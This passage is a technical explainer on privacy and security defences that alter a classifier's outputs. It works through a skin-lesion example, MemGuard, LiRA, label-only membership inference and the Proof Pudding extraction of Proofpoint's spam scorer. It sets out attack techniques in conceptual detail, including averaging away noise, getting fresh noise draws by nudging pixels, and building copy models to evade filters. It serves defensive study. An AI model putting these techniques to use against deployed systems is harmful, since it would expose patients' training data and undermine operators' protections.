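# Output perturbation and post-processing as privacy and security defences for deployed classifiers

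## What a classifier's output reveals and how it can be altered

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or loan applicants into those who will probably repay and those who will probably default. Companies and hospitals often run classifiers as a service, where a user sends an input over a network and gets an answer back without seeing the model itself. Someone who collects enough answers may still learn whose records the developers used for training, build a working copy of the model, or find inputs that it gets wrong.

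Output perturbation and post-processing defences change a classifier's answers before releasing them and leave the model itself unchanged. They are practical because an operator can add one to an existing classifier without retraining it. But the altered answers also go to legitimate users, such as a doctor or loan officer who relies on them.

### From input to label

Take a classifier that looks at a photograph of a skin lesion and chooses between four classes: mole, melanoma, keratosis (a harmless growth) and other. For each class it computes a raw score, called a logit. Suppose the logits for one photograph are 3.0, 2.2, 0.5 and −0.5. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

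p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of class i. The four exponentials are 20.09, 9.03, 1.65 and 0.61, and they add up to about 31.4. Dividing each by the total gives the confidence vector (0.640, 0.288, 0.053, 0.019). The label is the class with the largest entry, in this case mole.

The confidence vector depends only on the differences between logits, as Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) note in *ADS-C*, a paper on protecting classifiers from copying. Adding 5 to all four logits would leave the vector unchanged. The margin between the top two logits, 0.8 in the example, determines how much the logits can be disturbed before the label changes.

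### Why the answers help an attacker

A classifier usually gives higher confidence to records from its training set than to new ones, because training repeatedly pushes its scores on those records towards the right class. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) names this overfitting as the main reason it works. In *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019), a classifier trained on Texas hospital discharge records got 99.98% of its training records right but only 51.59% of new ones. A very high score for a patient therefore suggests that the patient's record was in the training set. If everyone in that set had the same disease, the score also suggests that the patient had it.

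In model extraction, an attacker sends inputs to a model, records its answers and trains a substitute model on the pairs, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*. An attacker who receives only a label learns one fact per query, such as that this lesion is a mole. The full vector also shows that melanoma came a fairly close second and that keratosis was about five times less likely than melanoma. Ullah and Khojasteh attribute most of the advantage of copying from scores to these relative probabilities among the losing classes. The copy is often a means to another goal, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST. An attacker who has a good copy can study it without query limits.

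Evasion means changing an input so that the classifier gets it wrong. An attacker who sees scores can alter a few pixels, keep the change if the melanoma score rises from 0.288 to 0.291, and try again. If the classifier returns only labels, the attacker sees "mole" both times and learns very little until the label flips. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks score-based and decision-based, and report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Both kinds of attack work, so hiding the scores makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it.

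### Three ways to alter an answer

Coarsening means returning less detail. The operator can round the scores, return only the top few classes, or return just the label (label-only output). Apart from rounding error, the information that remains matches the classifier's original output.

Output noise means adding random numbers to the logits, scores, votes or labels before release. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) adds noise to each logit before the softmax, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The noise weakened the membership attack without retraining, though the amount needed differed between models. For the skin lesion, suppose the four random draws are −0.6, +0.5, +0.2 and −0.1. The logits become 2.4, 2.7, 0.7 and −0.6, and melanoma now has the highest logit.

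A crafted perturbation is a change that the defender computes to mislead a particular kind of attacker. Jia and colleagues aim theirs at membership inference. The defender trains its own classifier to guess membership from confidence vectors, then looks for the smallest change to the vector that makes this classifier's guess 50:50. The changes must sum to zero, so that the result is still a set of probabilities, and their average total size must stay within a set limit. For the lesion, such a change might be −0.150, +0.060, +0.050 and +0.040, a total distortion of 0.30. Ullah and Khojasteh compute theirs to disrupt the training of a copy. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) alters the scores so that they lead an evasion attacker in the wrong direction.

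The table applies each defence to the same photograph.

| Answer returned | Mole | Melanoma | Keratosis | Other | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.640 | 0.288 | 0.053 | 0.019 | Mole |
| Coarsening, one decimal | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | Mole |
| Coarsening, top two classes | 0.640 | 0.288 | – | – | Mole |
| Coarsening, label only | – | – | – | – | Mole |
| Output noise, one draw | 0.387 | 0.523 | 0.071 | 0.019 | Melanoma |
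| Crafted perturbation | 0.490 | 0.348 | 0.103 | 0.059 | Mole |

Other papers group these methods differently. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), for instance, uses "confidence masking" to cover rounding, top-k scores and crafted changes, so a result about confidence masking may concern any of them.

### Keeping or changing the label

A label-preserving defence alters scores but never the top-ranked class. Coarsening preserves the top class except when rounding produces a tie (0.44 and 0.41 both become 0.4). Crafted perturbations preserve it if the designer makes this a constraint. Jia and colleagues do so because, they argue, even a 1% loss of correct labels may be intolerable in finance or healthcare. Ullah and Khojasteh compute the strongest perturbation that keeps the top class for each input, so the accuracy of the returned labels doesn't change. They also observe that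 earlier perturbation defences against copying did not guarantee this for each query.

Plain output noise can change the label, more often when the margin is small. With independent Laplace noise of scale 0.5 on each logit, melanoma would overtake mole in about 18% of answers for the example photograph. With a margin of 14, the same noise would almost never change the label. On CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, Ullah and Khojasteh measured a median margin of 14.4, but 2.4% of the inputs had a margin below 1. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, 13.4% did. Label changes therefore fall mostly on borderline inputs, which an average accuracy figure does not show.

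Keeping the label unchanged does not protect against an attacker who reads only labels, since that attacker sees exactly what an undefended classifier would have returned. It also does not guarantee that users are unaffected. Suppose a clinic refers every patient whose melanoma score is 0.30 or more. The unaltered score of 0.288 is below that threshold, but the crafted score of 0.348 is above it, and rounding 0.288 to 0.3 also meets it. Either alteration changes the patient's treatment, even though the label is still "mole".

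### Noise in other places

Defenders also add noise to inputs and to training. Results for those methods are not interchangeable with results for output noise, though they often appear together as if they were.

With input noise, the operator alters the photograph slightly before classifying it. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) tested this against eight query-based evasion attacks, four of which use only labels. Input noise can hamper a label-only attacker because the label of an image near the boundary between two classes may change from one query to the next. Changing the scores while preserving the label does not hamper this attacker, who uses only the label.

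Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common class. Vassilev and colleagues list it among the few evasion defences that have held up. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) tested whether the randomness itself protects the model by fixing the random seed, so that every input received the same set of disturbances. With about five or more copies, the fixed version resisted attack as well as the random one. The protection came from pooling the model's answers over a neighbourhood of the input, and unpredictability added nothing measurable. An operator who adds output noise runs the model once and disturbs the result, without any pooling, so the good results for smoothing are not evidence that output noise works.

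Adding noise during training changes the model itself, so the protection remains when the model is copied. The usual method, DP-SGD, adds noise to the updates that adjust the model's parameters. It provides differential privacy, which guarantees that one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a bounded factor. Output noise leaves the parameters untouched, so anyone who obtains the model file can bypass the defence. Hu and colleagues contrast DP-SGD with DP-Logits, which adds noise only to the logits at prediction time and limits the number of queries. The limit is important because an attacker can average out fresh noise by repeating a query.

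### Averaging the noise away

Suppose the operator adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each answer, and an attacker sends the same input n times and averages the answers. The summed noise has variance nσ², and dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², so the noise in the average has standard deviation σ/√n. With σ = 1.0, 100 repeats reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, and 10,000 reduce it to 0.01.

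For the skin lesion, the attacker would take the logarithm of the ratio between the mole score and the melanoma score. That recovers the logit margin, 0.8, plus the difference between two noise draws. If each draw has standard deviation 1.0, the difference has standard deviation 1.41, and a single answer says little about the margin. After 100 repeats the figure is 0.14 and the margin of 0.8 stands clear of it. (Averaging the probabilities directly works less well, because softmax bends the noise and leaves a bias that repetition does not remove.)

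Two papers appear to disagree on whether an attacker can overcome output noise by averaging repeated queries. *Output Randomization* (2021) tested averaging over 10, 50 and 100 samples and found that it let an adaptive attacker, who knew both the defence and the model's internals, overcome the noise. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) says that averaging is probably the best countermeasure, but argues that it would take too many repeated queries to be practical.

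Much of the disagreement probably arises because attackers need to measure different things. The number of repeated queries needed grows with the square of the noise-to-signal ratio. A membership attacker may want one fairly large number for one record, and can easily send 100 queries. A score-based evasion attacker who can only send queries compares two almost identical photographs whose log-ratios may differ by 0.01. With the noise above, it would take 40,000 repeats of each photograph just to reduce the noise to the size of that difference, and an attack needs many such comparisons. The same output noise can therefore seriously hinder evasion but only slightly hinder membership inference.

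### Fixing the noise for each input

The usual defence against averaging is to make the noise a fixed function of the input, so that the same photograph always gets the same answer and repeating the query reveals nothing new. Crafted perturbations that involve chance must also be fixed for each input. The defence of Jia and colleagues returns the altered vector with a probability equal to the distortion budget divided by the size of the change, capped at 1, and otherwise returns the true vector. With a budget of 0.09 and the change of 0.30 from the example, the altered vector would appear 30% of the time. If the choice were made afresh for each query, an attacker who repeated the query would soon see both vectors, measure the distance between them, work out the 30%, and discard the vector that appeared less often.

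Jia and colleagues close this gap with "one-time randomness". The defender rounds each feature of the input to a grid, computes a hash of the result (a short number that changes unpredictably if the data changes), and uses the hash to seed the random choice. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a post-processing method against score-based evasion, uses no randomness. The paper rejects a randomised version because an attacker could expose it by repeating a query, about five times on average in one calculated setting.

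Fixed noise is weak against inputs that are nearly the same. The rounding step is meant to stop an attacker from getting a new draw by altering the input slightly, but pushing one feature across a rounding boundary changes the whole hash. In a 64 × 64 photograph, many of the 4,096 pixels will have values close to a boundary. An attacker could nudge a different pixel each time, collect 100 different draws while the true scores hardly move, and average them as before. Records made of a few yes-or-no answers are harder to exploit in this way because even the smallest possible change to them is substantial.

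Databases that add noise to statistical answers faced the same problem earlier. *Diffix-Birch* (2018) describes an early scheme by Denning and colleagues that tied the noise to the whole query. An attacker could get a new draw by adding a condition that excluded nobody, or by writing "age + 1 = 51" instead of "age = 50". A later system, Diffix, used more elaborate fixed noise, but *When the signal is in the noise* (2018) showed that almost identical queries still produced independent samples. *Diffix Elm* (2022) relies on a second layer of noise tied to the people the answer covers, so rewording the query doesn't change that layer. A classifier has no obvious equivalent, because two slightly different photographs have no shared set of database records behind them. A defender would need some other stable summary of the image that an attacker could not change.

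If a defender derives plain additive noise from the input, the seed must include a secret key. Otherwise an attacker who knows the method can recompute the noise and subtract it. Because the noise is the same each time an input is repeated, any error it causes is also permanent for the person affected. If a patient's mole is wrongly classified as melanoma, sending the same photograph again returns the same wrong answer, which looks like confirmation. Fresh noise might give a different answer on the second try, which would at least show that the result was unreliable.

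## Deciding who needs which output

Altered scores reach legitimate users as well as attackers, so before choosing a defence the operator should find out who receives scores and what they do with them. Some systems release scores that nobody needs, and removing those does users little or no harm.

Attackers look for such leftovers. ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry called *Discover AI Model Outputs*. The entry covers class scores that the system doesn't need in order to function and that end users were never meant to see. These scores may appear in logs or in API replies, the messages that one program sends back to another.

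An inventory lists each place where scores leave the system, who can read them and which decision they inform. A clinic might use the skin lesion classifier internally and also offer it to the public through an app.

| Where scores appear | Who can read them | Decision that uses them | What to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist's screen | Clinic staff with a login | Referral at a melanoma score of 0.30 or more | Unaltered scores |
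| Reply to the public app | Anyone who installs the app | Whether to see a doctor | Label only |
| Heat map in the patient's report | The patient, and anyone the patient sends it to | None | Nothing |
| Header of the email carrying the report | Every mail server on the route | None | Nothing |
| Server logs | Engineers and an outside logging supplier | Fault-finding | Unaltered scores to engineers only, deleted after a set period |
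| Managers' dashboard | Clinic managers | Whether the classifier is getting worse | Weekly averages |

The second column should record who can read the scores, which may be more people than the designer intended. The app might display only "mole" but receive all four scores, which a user can read by inspecting the traffic on their own phone.

The third column often makes the choice easy. If no decision depends on a score, the operator can remove it. If a decision depends only on whether the score passes a fixed threshold, the system can apply the threshold to the unaltered score and release only the result. This avoids the mistaken referral that rounding would cause for the example lesion.

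### Proof Pudding

If a score stays in an overlooked place, an attacker can use it to copy the model. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code for doing this to the email scoring system of the security company Proofpoint. The code collects scored emails and uses them to train a copy of the scoring model. The attack is known as Proof Pudding and is listed as CVE-2019-20634 in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

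According to MITRE, the researchers discovered that Proofpoint's filter left its scores in email headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. They sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores. Using simple correlations, they picked out one score, "mlxlogscore", which generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer emails. They then trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in an email.

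The copy was offline, so they could search it for influential words without sending anything more to Proofpoint. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" scored well, while "software", "99" and "unsub" scored badly. They then wrote malicious emails that got good scores from the real filter and bypassed it.

A sender can't normally see the headers on mail that reaches someone else. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that the scores leaked through bounce messages. If an attacker wrote to an address that didn't exist, the filter scored the email and passed it to the customer's mail server, which returned it to the sender with the score still in the header.

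Proofpoint rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. It pointed out that mlxlogscore was an interim value that did not directly block anything, that the engine handled spam, not viruses, and that the company updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. These are fair points, since a copy trained on one batch of scores goes out of date. But the attack worked on the live system, and neither MITRE nor Proofpoint reports how many malicious emails got through, so the practical risk is hard to judge.

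Proofpoint mainly recommended rejecting mail for non-existent addresses at the filter, which stops the bounces. It also told customers, who mostly used the header to see scoring results in other services, that they could remove it without making the product less effective. An interim score that did not block any email by itself had been enough to train a useful copy of the classifier.

### Explanations as another way out

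Many classifiers return an explanation with the answer. A heat map marks the parts of an image that most influenced the result. A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as an extra £3,000 of income for a rejected loan applicant. Shapley values divide the score among the input features.

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, Liu and colleagues attacked image classifiers protected by MemGuard, a crafted perturbation that Jia and colleagues designed to mislead membership inference. The attacker uses an explanation to rank the regions of a photograph, disturbs the most or least important ones, and records how quickly the classifier's confidence falls. Despite MemGuard, the attack reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 across four explanation methods. AUC is the probability that an attack ranks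 a random training record above a random new one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

Oksuz and colleagues attribute this to the explanations, which MemGuard leaves unprotected, but they are probably only part of the reason. Liu and colleagues also tried a version of the attack that altered regions of the image without using explanations to guide it, and this too did much better than older attacks. Some of the attack's strength therefore comes from sending many altered copies of the same photograph. Removing the heat maps should weaken the attack, but might not restore the protection MemGuard gives against simpler ones.

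Counterfactuals reveal where the decision changes, even if the service returns no scores. In a study also included in the review, Aïvodji and colleagues used them to train a copy of a classifier. On a standard set of census records, the copy agreed with the original on about 93% of cases after 1,000 queries. Copying was easier when each answer included several different counterfactuals. A lender with a legal duty to give reasons can't simply remove counterfactuals, but it may be able to give one instead of five.

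Even with explanations switched off, an attacker can estimate one from ordinary predictions or get hold of a report meant for someone else. Luo and colleagues tested the second method on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They sent in their own data to learn how Shapley values related to inputs, then reconstructed other people's private inputs from those people's reports. The victims didn't need to be in the training data, so defences against membership inference don't address this attack. The operator has to store and share such a report as carefully as the medical or financial record behind it.

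Oksuz and colleagues identify two further routes: staff access to training and debugging tools, and the release of a simplified model that explains the original. Query limits no longer help once the operator has released the simplified model.

### Writing down the attacker's access

An operator can't judge a defence without saying whom it is meant to stop. Researchers often write only that the attacker has "black-box" access, meaning that the model's internals are hidden. Oksuz and colleagues object that the term covers both a service that returns only a label and one that returns the exact gradient, which shows how the output responds to each input feature. In an experiment by Milli and colleagues on handwritten digits, a copy needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 label queries.

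The review offers a template with six entries. For one possible attacker on the lesion classifier, they might be:

- **Goal:** find out whether a particular patient was in the training data.
- **Knowledge of the model:** the type of network, but not its parameters.
- **Prediction output:** labels from the public app.
- **Explanations:** one heat map from a report that the patient forwarded.
- **Other data:** the patient's photograph and 5,000 public photographs of lesions.
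- **Query budget:** 9,000, with each query chosen after seeing the previous answer.

The query budget is the number of accounts multiplied by the daily limit per account and the number of days. Here the attacker has three accounts, each allowed 100 queries a day, and is willing to continue for 30 days, so the budget is 9,000 queries. An operator who assumed one account and one day would have estimated 100.

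The operator can compare this budget with the number of queries attacks usually need. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a non-profit's security guide, roughly estimates that evasion takes thousands of queries if the attacker knows nothing about the model, and that membership inference can take a single query if the attacker already has a person in mind. The NIST taxonomy gives a lower figure for recent evasion techniques, fewer than 1,000 queries, which is safer to plan with. A budget of 9,000 could be enough for evasion on either estimate, and it is far more than this attacker needs to test one patient.

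### When altering outputs is pointless

Altering a model's answers gives no protection against attackers who can run the model themselves. They can do so when a company has published the model's parameters (its weights), and a model inside a phone app is nearly as exposed. MITRE records that researchers at Skyld recovered models from the Google Photos app for Android, including those for detecting faces and objects. Some of the files were encrypted, but the researchers captured them when the app decrypted them for use, so rounding the scores on the phone would not have hindered the recovery.

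An attacker who wants to evade a classifier may need only a similar model. In a transfer attack, the attacker finds a misleading input by experimenting on a different model and then uses it on the target. OWASP says this requires no queries to the target. In 2020, MITRE's own security testers fooled a commercial face identification service with a printed pattern, which they had designed using a stand-in model built from openly available data. They queried the service to learn which people it could identify, but noisy scores would not have stopped them from building the stand-in.

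Membership inference differs from evasion because it targets information about the training data. Another hospital's lesion classifier may make the same mistakes as the clinic's, so an attacker could use it to prepare an evasion attack, but it wasn't trained on data from the clinic's patients and can't reveal who they were. A clinic whose classifier resembles a public one could therefore have a good privacy reason to alter its scores, but very little reason to alter them to prevent evasion.

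### What the official and community guidance recommends

MITRE's entry on this defence, "Predictive AI Output Obfuscation" (revised July 2026), recommends limiting outputs to what the application requires. This may mean withholding scores, logits, rankings or even labels, or making them less precise. MITRE presents this as a way to make models harder to copy or evade. The entry does not mention membership inference or state any limits on how well the defence works.

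OWASP's "obscure confidence" control also covers membership inference, and OWASP is more open about the weaknesses. Attackers can estimate a hidden score by varying the input slightly and seeing when the answer changes, and label-only membership inference remains possible. OWASP also compares the control to gradient masking, which hides the direction an evasion attacker should move in but leaves the model just as easy to fool. It calls this fragile as a sole defence and advises operators to test how much the risk falls.

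OWASP makes an exception where users need confidence information, as in medical decision support, but still advises minimising it by rounding or adding noise. Rounding can be reasonable if it leaves enough precision for the decision. Noise is much harder to justify for a doctor, because it can randomly move a patient's score across a referral threshold.

NIST (2025) wrote its taxonomy to establish a common language and to inform later standards and practice guides. The taxonomy also describes mitigations, but an operator will probably find it most useful for defining the attacks.

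Neither MITRE nor OWASP specifies how many decimals to keep. That depends on the decisions in the inventory.

### Full scores for professionals, labels for the public

An operator who gives everyone the same output must choose between a score detailed enough for a dermatologist and one coarse enough for anonymous users. The operator can avoid this compromise by giving the dermatologist the full confidence vector after login and giving anonymous users of the app only a label. OWASP recommends permissions based on a person's role and purpose, and Oksuz and colleagues cite a 2025 review that suggests the same for explanations.

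The main weakness is that professional accounts become worth stealing. OWASP warns about insiders and compromised accounts, and one stolen password would give an attacker every score that the clinic withholds from the public. But professional accounts are also easier to monitor. If a dermatologist normally submits 40 photographs a day, 2,000 in one night will stand out, and the clinic will know whom to contact.

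The public loses some useful information. A person whose lesion scores 0.640 for mole and 0.288 for melanoma sees the same word, "mole", as someone whose mole score is 0.99. The clinic could add a third answer, such as "uncertain, see a doctor", based on the unaltered scores. An attacker would then learn a little more about where the boundary lies, but that risk seems worth accepting for a possible cancer.

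Separate outputs are still better than adding the same noise for everyone, which would make the doctor's scores less reliable in order to hinder people who never needed scores. But separate outputs don't protect the public app from label-only attacks, so the operator also has to limit how many queries each person can make.

### Rate limits and query monitoring

A rate limit slows an attacker down. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about 167 hours, or seven days, at one query a minute. That may give the operator time to notice. At the same rate, an attack that needs 1,000 queries takes less than 17 hours and could finish by the next morning. The limit doesn't delay a membership attack that needs only one query.

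Limits per account also fail if accounts are easy to create. MITRE describes a campaign in which three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send over 16 million queries to Anthropic's language model Claude, to train their own models. That averages roughly 670 queries per account, which few operators would find suspicious. Claude is not a classifier, but queries to a classifier could be spread across accounts in the same way. OWASP therefore recommends adding an overall cap, and identity checks that make new accounts harder to create. It also warns against limits that would block urgent work, such as medical triage or emergency dispatch.

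Monitoring looks for patterns across queries. A long run of nearly identical photographs with slowly rising confidence suggests a search for an evasive input, while inputs spread evenly over every possible value suggest an attempt to copy the model. OWASP advises comparing each input with many earlier ones, because an attacker can hide a search by mixing in unrelated photographs. The same check could catch someone who repeats a query to average out noise, or who changes one pixel at a time to get new draws of the noise. It works less well when an attacker spreads the queries over many accounts, or needs so few that they look like normal use, as Aïvodji and colleagues found with counterfactuals.

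OWASP lists adding noise to the account's output as one possible response to a suspicious account. This keeps scores accurate for everyone else. But researchers and hospital staff who test a system thoroughly can look like attackers, and a doctor flagged by mistake would receive unreliable scores without knowing it. For a medical classifier, it would be safer to suspend the account openly and ask the user to get in touch.

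## Hiding who was in the training data

Rate limits and monitoring do little to stop someone who needs only one answer about one patient. Defences against membership inference therefore change the classifier's output, usually by making the scores of training records resemble those of other records. Their main weakness is that most leave the predicted label unchanged, and labels also reveal membership.

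### Why training records get higher scores

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to reduce its loss on the training records. For a record whose correct class is y, the loss is usually −log p_y, where p_y is the score the classifier gives to that class. A score of 0.640 gives a loss of 0.446, and a score of 0.95 gives 0.051. Training lowers the loss on new records only to the extent that they resemble the training records.

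Including a record in the training data changes its score much more for some records than for others. A classifier trained on thousands of ordinary moles will score another one well whether or not it was in the training set. But the classifier may get a mole that looks like a melanoma right only by partly memorising it, so that mole's score depends heavily on whether it was in the training set. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained 1,024 classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared the loss on individual images when they were in the training data and when they were not. The two sets of losses were much further apart for some images than for others.

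A classifier can be only slightly more accurate on its training data than on new data but much more confident, so an operator who checks only accuracy would miss most of the difference. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that correctly labelled 99.94% of their training images and 93.63% of new images. The average loss was 0.0032 on the training images and 0.2272 on the new ones, 71 times as high.

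### The loss-threshold test

The simplest membership test guesses "member" whenever the loss is below a threshold τ:

−log p_y < τ

The attack takes one query, and the attacker must know the record's correct class. With τ = 0.1, the attacker would infer that a lesion scoring 0.95 for its correct class was part of the training data and that one scoring 0.640 was not.

Carlini and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% accuracy on new images. On an equal mix of members and non-members, the guess was right about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most certain, only 48% were members, because many easy images get a very low loss whether or not the classifier trained on them. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, so the test is good at ruling out membership but can't reliably confirm it.

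### The likelihood-ratio test

The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, corrects for how easy each record is. Carlini and colleagues' attacker first trains many classifiers, called shadow models, on data similar to the target's. Half of them include the record in question and half do not. The attacker notes the score that each shadow model gives to the record's correct class and converts it:

φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

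The conversion stretches out scores close to 0 or 1, so that the results roughly follow a normal distribution. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the models that included the record (mean μ_in, variance σ²_in) and another to those that did not (μ_out, σ²_out). Then the attacker queries the real classifier once, converts its score, and computes

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

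where N is the height of the normal curve at φ. A large Λ means that the score is much more typical of classifiers that trained on the record.

Suppose the clinic's classifier gives two moles the same score of 0.95, and all the standard deviations are 1.0.

| | Ordinary mole | Unusual mole |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the correct class | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Loss | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Converted score φ | 2.94 | 2.94 |
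| Average φ without the record in training | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Average φ with the record in training | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Likelihood ratio Λ | 0.97 | 20 |

The loss test gives the same result for both photographs. LiRA provides no evidence about whether the ordinary mole's photograph was in the training set, but the unusual mole's score is 20 times more likely if its photograph was in the set than if it wasn't. That ratio would raise an attacker's initial suspicion of 1% to about 17%, not to 95%.

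Attackers who want to identify individual members need a low false-positive rate, which is the share of non-members that a test wrongly flags. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Carlini and colleagues found 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100 with LiRA, but 0.0% on both with the loss test. They used 256 shadow models, which took about six minutes each to train, or roughly 26 hours in total. The same models can be used to test every record in the dataset. A version that needs less computing uses only models trained without the record, and it found at most a fifth fewer members.

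Jebreel and colleagues think these results overstate the danger to a well-built classifier. They repeated the attack on classifiers trained with stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied distortions of the training images, and on others that also started from a network pretrained on a large public dataset. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of members the attack found fell from 10.3% to 2.7% with the stronger measures, and to 0.5% when pretraining was added. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 94.1% and then to 97.0%.

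Jebreel and colleagues also made the attacker choose the threshold from shadow models, because a real attacker has no list of the target's members to tune it on. If 1% of the candidates were members, about 67% of the people flagged on the classifier with the stronger measures were members. When the researchers repeated the training with different random choices, the attacker flagged very different people. They say the risk remains, since an attacker can still start from a list that is two-thirds right. But the results suggest that an operator who can retrain should reduce overfitting first. Output defences mainly appeal to operators who can't retrain.

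### How MemGuard works

MemGuard, from Jia and colleagues, adds crafted perturbations to confidence vectors to fool the classifier an attacker uses to test for membership. The defender doesn't know which classifier the attacker will use, so it trains its own and assumes that changes which fool one will also fool the other. This defence classifier is a small neural network that outputs the probability g that a confidence vector came from a training record.

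If g is already 0.5 for a query, MemGuard returns the true vector. Otherwise it searches for a change that brings g to 0.5, then chooses at random between the altered vector and the true one, within the distortion budget. The search changes the logits, because softmax turns any set of logits into valid probabilities, and it tries to minimise

|h| + c₂ · max(0, z_other − z_top) + c₃ · d

The first term uses h, the raw score behind g, which is zero when the guess is 50:50. In the second term, z_top is the altered logit of the original top class and z_other is the largest of the rest, so this term adds a penalty only if the label changes. The third term, d, is the total change to the confidence vector. The search moves the logits in up to 300 small steps and stops when h changes sign with the label intact. It then starts again with c₃ ten times larger, which puts more weight on keeping the change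 small. It repeats this until a search fails, then uses the last change that worked.

For the example lesion, the crafted vector (0.490, 0.348, 0.103, 0.059) corresponds to lowering the mole logit by 0.27 and raising the other three by 0.19, 0.66 and 1.13. The margin between mole and melanoma shrinks from 0.80 to 0.34, but mole still has the highest logit.

Jia and colleagues push g's output to 50:50, where reversing its guesses gains the attacker nothing. They rejected pushing it all the way to the wrong answer because an attacker who knew about the defence could reverse every guess.

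Without the defence, the strongest attack tested on a set of location check-ins guessed membership correctly 81.1% of the time. With an average distortion of about 0.8, every attack tested did no better than random guessing. That is a lot of distortion, because it moves 0.4 of the probability from some classes to others. On images of tissue samples, a distortion between 0.3 and 0.7 was enough, depending on the attack.

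Jia and colleagues assumed that an attacker would know the method and could repeat queries, so they fixed the random choice for each input to ensure that a repeated query would reveal nothing new. They also tested two attacks adapted to the defence. One rounded the scores to one decimal place to try to remove the defence's changes, and the other trained the attack classifier on both altered and unaltered score vectors.

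### A stronger test of MemGuard

In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) argued that both of these attacks were too weak. Rounding doesn't remove large changes, and the training method used in the other attack works poorly on new vectors. Their attacker runs MemGuard on a shadow model and uses the defended scores to choose the threshold for each class that best separates members from non-members. This attack requires full knowledge of the defence but only one query per record.

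They also tried something much simpler, which was to guess "member" whenever the classifier gets the record right.

| Records | Attack | Accuracy without MemGuard | Accuracy with MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check-ins | Best attack from Jia and colleagues | 81.1% | 50.1% |
| Location check-ins | Score threshold for each class | 76.3% | 69.1% |
| Location check-ins | Correct or not | 68.7% | 68.7% |
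| Texas hospital discharges | Best attack from Jia and colleagues | 74.0% | 50.3% |
| Texas hospital discharges | Score threshold for each class | 79.0% | 74.1% |
| Texas hospital discharges | Correct or not | 74.2% | 74.2% |

The correctness test depends only on how much better the classifier does on its training records. On an equal mix of members and non-members, its accuracy is

½ + (training accuracy − accuracy on new records) / 2

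With the accuracies given earlier for the Texas hospital classifier (99.98% and 51.59%), the formula gives 74.2%, which matches what Song and Mittal measured. No defence that leaves every predicted label unchanged can reduce an attacker's accuracy below this figure, however it alters the scores.

The table shows that MemGuard worked better than the headline result suggests, because it hid most of the extra information in the scores. An attacker who knew the defence gained almost nothing from the scores beyond what the labels already revealed (69.1% against 68.7% for the location records). But a classifier that is right about every training record and only half of the others reveals a great deal through its labels alone, so 50.1% was not a realistic measure of its privacy.

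### Attacks that use only labels

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* showed that an attacker who sees only labels can learn more than the correctness test reveals, by measuring how much a record must change before its label changes. Training tends to push the boundary between classes away from training records, so a record far from the boundary is more likely to have been in the training data.

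In a simple two-class model (logistic regression), distance to the boundary and confidence carry exactly the same information:

distance = log(p / (1 − p)) / ‖w‖

Here p is the score of the predicted class and ‖w‖ is the length of the model's weight vector. If ‖w‖ is 2, a record with a score of 0.95 lies 1.47 from the boundary and one with a score of 0.64 lies 0.29 from it. The numerator is the converted score that LiRA uses, so an attacker who measures the distance recovers the hidden score up to a constant factor. The match is only approximate for a neural network, because its boundary is curved, but it proved close enough for the attack to work.

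An attacker can estimate the distance in several ways. For photographs, the paper used an evasion attack called HopSkipJump, which starts from an image with a different label and moves it towards the target photograph, staying close to the boundary, until it can get no closer. The remaining gap is the estimated distance. An easier method is to add random noise to the photograph many times and count how often the label stays the same. If the label is still "mole" 95 times out of 100 for one lesion and 60 times for another, the first is probably further from the boundary. For records made of yes-or-no answers, the attacker flips a few answers at random instead.

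The researchers tested the random-change method with 10,000 queries per record against the strongest version of MemGuard, which had no limit on how much it could alter the scores.

| Records | Attack | Accuracy without MemGuard | Accuracy with MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
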